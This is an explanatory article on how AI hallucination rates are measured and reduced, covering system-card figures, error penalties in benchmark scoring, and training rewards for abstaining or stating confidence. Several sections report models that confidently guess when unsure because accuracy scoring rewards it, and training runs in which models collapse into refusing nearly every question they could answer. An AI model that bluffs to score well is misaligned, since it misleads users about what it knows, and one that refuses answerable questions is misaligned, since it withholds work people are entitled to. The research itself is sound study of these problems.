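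Figures from different system cards do not form a reliable trend, even when they describe the same model. In December 2025 OpenAI published new results for GPT-5 alongside those for GPT-5.2. According to AIgazine, GPT-5 Thinking made incorrect claims in 1.1% of cases, a quarter of the August figure, but the share of its responses containing a major error rose from 4.8% in August to 7.3%. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 in the December results, which compared the two directly, but its 5.8% would look worse if compared with GPT-5's 4.8% from August.

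OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that readers should generally not compare its safety test scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. It adds that error rates on deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average use. The same caution applies to AA-Omniscience, whose questions are much harder than most questions people ask chatbots.

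Even in direct comparisons, newer models sometimes do worse. The best-known example comes from PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about public figures. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, both models did worse on this test than an older reasoning model, o1.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini's higher hallucination rate because the model is smaller and knows less about the world. But o3 was more accurate than o1 and still hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones, but said it needed more research to understand the cause. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of them, and o3 to only 8%.

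Similar reversals occurred in 2026. Between Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Most of that increase comes from the choice of denominator. Wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, and from about 25% to 26% of the questions answered. The newer version gained 1.8 percentage points in both right and wrong answers, so its net score did not change.

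Anthropic reported the same pattern for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. On factual questions answered without looking anything up, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Claude Opus 5, from July, also tended to answer when uncertain, and The Decoder reported that its hallucination rate had risen to 50%. Anthropic's assessment found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. By contrast, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

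In several of these reversals, the newer model had at least as much factual knowledge as the older one but declined to answer less often. A later release could bring the rate back down by declining more often, with no gain in knowledge. A rise or fall in the rate is therefore poor evidence that hallucination is getting out of control or that developers have nearly eliminated it, unless the accuracy and abstention figures support that conclusion.

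### Would better accuracy end hallucination?

A model with perfect accuracy would make no errors, and OpenAI accepts that some models have come close to this on "simplistic" tests such as SimpleQA. Higher accuracy also lowers the maximum error rate, since a model that is right 79% of the time can be wrong at most 21% of the time.

Better accuracy will not end hallucination, because some questions, such as one about an unlisted birthday, have no answer that a model can find. Others are ambiguous. A user who asks when "the Springfield bridge" opened may mean a bridge in any of several towns, and a model cannot know which without asking. OpenAI adds that some questions require more reasoning than small models can do, though a larger model may be able to answer them.

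Suppose 5% of users' questions have no findable answer and two models answer all the others correctly. One model guesses at the remaining 5%, and the other abstains.

| | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 0% |

Both models are as accurate as knowledge can make them, but only one still hallucinates. The other is better for users entirely because it abstains, and further gains in knowledge cannot remove that advantage.

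The share of unanswerable questions may change as models improve. If people learn that a chatbot handles simple questions well, they may ask it more obscure ones. Its error rate in use could then fall more slowly than its error rate on a fixed set of test questions, or even rise, and the test cannot detect this.

### What web search changes

Web search can supply facts that a model never learned. If a birthday was missing from the training text, the model may be able to read it on a web page. Search can also help with facts that the model has stored but fails to recall, as the profiles did in the experiment with pairs of similar scientists.

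The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025) relays Mashable's report that OpenAI's documentation gave GPT-5.2 Thinking an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, down from 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5, and that the rate was lower still with web browsing. AIgazine's figures for responses with a major error are probably the ones with browsing: 5.8% for GPT-5.2, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5. If so, browsing roughly halved GPT-5.2's rate, and GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 without browsing but worse with it.

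Search cannot find information that nobody has put online, and it does not tell a model which of several bridges the user means. It can also introduce new errors. A page may be false or out of date, such as an old notice giving the address of a polling station that has since moved. A model that repeats the address as current presents a falsehood as fact, even though it copied its source accurately. The model may also find a page about a different person with the same name, or misread the right page. And it may not search at all if it is confident in a wrong answer.

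Search does not change the incentive to guess either. OpenAI's preprint points out that scoring by accuracy still rewards a guess when a search fails to produce a confident answer, and that searching may not help with errors such as miscounted letters. Even with browsing on, about one in 21 gpt-5-thinking responses to ChatGPT users' prompts still contained a major error, as did about one in nine from gpt-5-main.

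These measurements may miss some errors. For the December results, OpenAI used an AI grader that could search the web. Such a grader may be unable to refute a false claim about something the web does not cover, and it may accept a false claim if it relies on the same faulty page as the model it is grading. It can also mark a true claim as false, so the net effect on the published rates is unknown.

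### How low a rate is low enough

A lower rate does not guarantee fewer false answers in total. The share of responses with a major error fell by a factor of about 4.6 from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. If people asked five times as many questions of the same kind, they would still receive more responses with major errors than before. Each response would be less likely to contain one, but the total matters for harms that accumulate, such as false statements that people copy into articles, court filings or web pages.

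Small error rates also add up over long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a model has an independent 1% chance of making an error at each. The chance that it makes no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. Halving the error rate to 0.5% per step reduces this only to about 39%. Keeping it below 5% would require an error rate of no more than about one in 2,000 steps.

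This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. An error rate of 1% per step means an average of one error per task, but the errors could be concentrated in a few tasks. In the extreme case, 1% of tasks would go wrong at every step and the other 99% would contain no errors. Real errors probably cluster to some extent, since a false claim early in a task can lead to others. Many tasks also include checks that catch errors before they do harm, so the chance of delivering a faulty result can be lower than the 63% chance of making an error. For example, a programmer's tests may expose an invented command, which the model can then correct.

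In some work, though, a single uncorrected error is enough to spoil the result. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work that it built with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Graders compare each finished document with the source documents, and a document that contains a material hallucination earns nothing, even if it meets every other requirement. A model that rarely makes false claims can still do badly by this standard if its documents are long.

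Another concern is that people will check answers less as errors become rarer. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, while its users go from checking 80% of answers to checking 20%. If every check catches the error, the share of answers with unnoticed errors stays at 4%. If users kept checking 80% of answers, that share would fall to 1%. Axios warned of a similar effect in 2026. The effect is plausible, but Axios was predicting how people would behave and had not measured it.

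The case for treating a low rate as a solution is that people already rely on sources that are sometimes wrong, including doctors, newspapers and their own memories. They accept some errors because checking everything would be more trouble than the errors are. Suppose a wrong answer wastes an hour of a user's time, and checking an answer takes five minutes and always reveals an error. Checking 100 answers would take 500 minutes. If 22% of them were wrong, the share of o3's responses that had major errors, leaving them unchecked would waste 1,320 minutes, so checking would be worthwhile. At gpt-5-thinking's rate of 4.8%, the errors would waste only 288 minutes. This user would do better to stop checking, and could reasonably say that hallucination was no longer much of a problem.

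That conclusion depends on how much harm an error does. For a lawyer who could lose a week's work, about 2,400 minutes, over one invented case, checking would still be worthwhile at an error rate of 1%. It also depends on what the user asks. A published average combines easy and hard questions, so someone who mostly asks about obscure people or recent changes may face a much higher error rate than the average.

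## Scoring and training that make admitting uncertainty pay

Scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, so the classic remedy is to take points off for errors. Kalai and colleagues add that test designers should tell the model how many points it will lose for an error. Other researchers have built similar incentives into training or a model's instructions.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect a score of

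p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when

p > L/(1 + L) = t

A tester sets the correctness threshold t by choosing L = t/(1 − t). The table shows the expected scores at four thresholds for two answers, one 60% likely to be right and the other 80%.

| Threshold (t) | Penalty (L) | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
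| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

OpenAI's preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at about 67%.

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version's scores, so both versions rank models in the same order. Kalai and colleagues used abstention rewards in their experiment because such rewards are easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

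C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can decline to classify an item. Some exams, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and, in earlier years, the American SAT and GRE, also penalise wrong answers or give partial credit for blanks. With a mild penalty, such as a quarter of a mark for a wrong answer to a question with five options, the threshold is 20%, the same as the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing then gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out even one option should still guess.

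### What an open rubric adds

Testers have usually applied error penalties when marking answers, without telling the model about them. With an open rubric, they state the scoring in the question. For example, they might tell the model that an error loses 1 point, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty for errors, they tell it to make its best guess.

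The table takes the calibrated model that answered 1,000 questions in an earlier example and gives its total score under three policies for answering.

| Model answers when | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | **815** | 630 | 260 | −850 |
| At least 50% sure | 795 | **690** | 480 | −150 |
| At least 90% sure | 675 | 650 | **600** | **450** |

The model's factual knowledge is the same in every row, but no single policy is best for every penalty. If the test doesn't state the penalty, the model's score depends partly on whether its usual level of caution happens to suit that penalty. A model that is told the penalty can choose the best policy each time.

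Stating the threshold also avoids an argument about what it should be. Developers would struggle to agree on one hidden penalty for everyone, because how much an error matters depends on the task and the user. OpenAI's preprint argues that a stated threshold can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, and still be fair. The preprint also proposes adding thresholds to established tests, such as the software benchmark SWE-bench, and not only to specialised tests of hallucination.

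### An experiment with four leading models

In a February 2026 experiment on SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring with open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt the technique described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows average scores per question without the technique and then with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
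|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The technique lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores. With open rubrics, the technique raised every model's score, including at penalties of 3 and 9, so a developer who kept only changes that improved that score would adopt it.

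However, the technique also raised every score under a closed rubric with a penalty of 1, so the penalty was enough to make the technique worthwhile even when the models did not know about it. Telling the models about the penalty mainly improved their own decisions. Without the technique, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question stated the penalty.

The improvement under an open rubric with no penalty has a different explanation. For that case, the researchers changed the technique so that the model chose the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining. Under a closed rubric, the question would not indicate which version of the technique to use.

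Without the technique, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although its instructions were to answer only when it was more than 75% confident. The models were overconfident even when the prompt stated the penalty for an error.

Open rubrics also reversed the ranking of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. o4-mini had the higher accuracy under a closed rubric, but when the instructions told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy under the closed rubric therefore reflected caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

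These results are good evidence about which changes a score would favour, but Kalai and colleagues did not train any models, so the results do not show what training with such scores would do. They also do not show that a model selected for doing well with stated penalties would abstain more in ordinary conversation.

### Rewarding abstention in training

Other researchers have used the threshold rule as a training reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options, adding "I don't know" as a fifth. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong answer −1, while the reward for abstaining, r, varied between runs. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Each cell in the last two columns gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers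 and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

At the lowest reward, the threshold was no higher than the chance of guessing correctly at random among four options, and neither model abstained. At the highest reward, training cut Qwen's error rate from 32.5% to 10.3%. But it also cut Qwen's accuracy from 67.5% to 48.0%, and Granite stopped answering altogether.

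Some of Qwen's improvement did not need training. Offering the untrained model the option to abstain reduced its error rate to 27.3% and left its accuracy at 65.4%. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and an abstention scores 0, the untrained model with this option scores 38.1 points per 100 questions, and the model trained with the highest reward scores 37.7. If an error loses 3 points, the untrained model scores −16.5 and the trained one 17.1. Training was therefore worthwhile only if errors were heavily penalized. The test had about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

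Reinforcement learning cannot teach a model to abstain by rewarding abstention if the model never abstains. On mathematics problems without answer options, Granite abstained 0.03% of the time before training and never after reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. Jha and colleagues then taught it to abstain before the reinforcement learning, using examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. With a reward of −0.5, this model abstained on 39% of the problems. Its error rate fell from 54% to 26%, but its accuracy also fell, from 46% to 35%.

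### How training can end in refusing everything

Granite's complete refusal matches a prediction by Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They studied models in which the decision to answer depends partly on something all questions share, such as a general readiness to answer. If such a model's accuracy is below the threshold, answering everything loses points on average. Training then makes the model less ready to answer, so it stops answering even questions it would get right.

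A model that hardly ever answers has trouble learning to answer again, because it gives training hardly any right answers to reward. The effect of training on the decision to answer is proportional to a × (1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. This product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Che and colleagues prove that the usual form of this penalty is multiplied by the same factor as the reward, so any push it gives the model back towards answering fades along with the reward. The failure is also easy to miss, because the average reward starts below zero and rises towards it as the model stops answering, which looks like steady improvement in the training record.

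They tested the prediction on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering, across 500 questions it knew well, fell from 100% to 0.8% or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control condition, they removed the rewards for questions the model usually got wrong, and it kept answering the others. A 7-billion-parameter model, trained only once, stopped answering just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers had chosen a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points, so the experiment shows that this collapse can happen but not how common it is.

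The results of Jha and colleagues fit this condition. Granite's original accuracy was about 47%, and it abstained on a majority of questions only when the threshold was 50% or 65%. Qwen's original accuracy was above all four thresholds, and it did not abstain on a majority of questions at any of them. A penalty that is safe for one model may therefore make a weaker model abstain on nearly every question.

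A common training method can also change the threshold without the developer intending it. It compares several attempts at the same question and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary. If only one attempt gives an answer and that answer is wrong, the rescaled penalty is the same whether the original penalty was 1 point or 9. When answers are this rare, the model learns a threshold of 50% whatever threshold the developer chose.

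Other studies report better results. *TIAR* (2026) reports that an earlier method, TruthRL, reduced hallucination by 19.1% by giving different rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *KARL* (2026) argues that methods like TruthRL still make models refuse too often and lower their accuracy. Che and colleagues consider TruthRL's success compatible with their theory, because it used a penalty of 1 and its training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining.

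*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to keep models that search for information from refusing too often. The reward is lower on questions the model is likely to answer correctly, and it falls further if the training process detects that the model is collapsing into refusal.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach has the model answer every question in training and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

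c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence accurately. Without the separate point for correctness, a model could get the highest possible reward by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

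Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 20,000 questions that required combining information from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from many questions. They compared the result with the same base model trained only to be correct. Calibration error here is calculated from the model's stated confidence.

| Training reward | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
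|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also helped the model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, which calibration alone does not guarantee. On the six other tests, a right answer had a 68% chance of receiving a higher confidence than a wrong one, compared with 50%, or chance level, for the model trained only to be correct. Even so, a calibration error of 0.21 is large for a user who wants to rely on a 90% threshold.

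Training of this kind does not make a model abstain. Che and colleagues recommend leaving the decision to abstain until the model is in use, when a program can withhold any answer whose confidence is below the threshold. The developer can then choose a different threshold for each use without retraining. The model also cannot learn to refuse everything, because it has to answer every question in training.

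Their own version gives correctness twice as much weight. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the model's confidence passed the threshold on about 80% of questions, up from 47%. The confidence figures came from a small program that read the model's internal state. The experiment did not test whether the model could state equally useful figures in words.

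### Stating the rewards in a prompt

Developers can also state rewards in a model's instructions, without retraining it. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Under these rewards, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right. The instructions also asked for a confidence figure and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

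The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Instructions | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Right, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53.3% | 45% | 52% |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 23% | 6% |
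| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 36% | 20% |

To check whether the model abstained on the right questions under the I-CALM instructions, the researchers made it guess whenever it had abstained. It had withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. But only 64.5% of the answers it gave were right, and under the stated rewards each answer needed at least a 70% chance of being right.

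Zong and colleagues regard the simpler instructions as too cautious, especially since they made a small Llama model answer only 0.2% of the questions. For GPT-5 mini, however, the two sets of instructions score almost the same when the penalty for an error is 1, and the simpler set does better when the penalty is 3.

The full I-CALM instructions were not always the best way to use a model's confidence. When the researchers instead ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept the same number, only 32.3% were wrong. On average across the three models tested, though, the instructions did better than this ranking.

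### Who has adopted error penalties

The net score Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6 subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the net score as the key measure in three tests of factual knowledge.

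Claude Mythos 5.1 answered more factual questions correctly than Mythos 5, so it would have ranked higher on accuracy alone. But it also gave more wrong answers, and Anthropic reported a slightly lower net score for it.

Artificial Analysis also uses a net score in its AA-Omniscience test. OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it does not quantify these differences.

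These examples show that leading organisations accept the principle of penalising errors, but the examples fall short of the change to the main scoreboards that OpenAI called for in its post. Anthropic and Artificial Analysis apply their penalties in tests of factual knowledge, where hallucination is already a central concern.

### Objections to the remedy

Companies may have a commercial reason not to make chatbots abstain more often. Users notice when a chatbot refuses to answer, but they often don't notice the errors it avoids by refusing. If the calibrated model in the earlier example answered only when it was at least 90% sure, it would withhold 300 of 1,000 answers, 160 of which would have been wrong. Some users might respond to the refusals by moving to a competitor that always answered.

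New scoring rules do not remove this pressure, because they can show a company that a model that abstains more often has as much knowledge as one that guesses, but they can't make customers prefer it. The objection is weaker for legal or medical work, where a customer may lose far more from a false answer than from a missing one. A chatbot can also give an uncertain answer with a clear warning. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring does not cover this option, because it allows only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

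Estimating uncertainty can also take much more computation. The technique in the Nature experiment at least doubles it, because every question needs two full answers and a comparison. This is a serious problem for a service with many users, but not every method has it. The models of Damani and colleagues output a confidence estimate in the same response as the answer, and the I-CALM instructions also work in a single response.

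A high penalty can reward excessive caution. At penalties of 3 and 9, a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored zero and beaten all four leading models in the Nature experiment, so a leaderboard that used only those penalties would rank a useless program first. Testing each model at several penalties, including zero, would expose the problem, because the program would have an accuracy of zero.

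The hardest objection to answer is that real users rarely state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use here. A person who asks about an elevator's weight limit expects the chatbot to recognise that an error could be dangerous, without being told the penalty for one. An open rubric tests whether a model can follow a stated threshold, but not whether it can choose a sensible one.

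Developers could set the threshold in the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, making it higher for a medical service than for a trivia game. That would help only if the model followed the threshold, and the four leading models followed thresholds poorly. A general-purpose chatbot would still have to judge the stakes of each question. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed-rubric tests could measure this ability by penalizing each error according to the harm it would do, but note that such harm is difficult to assess.
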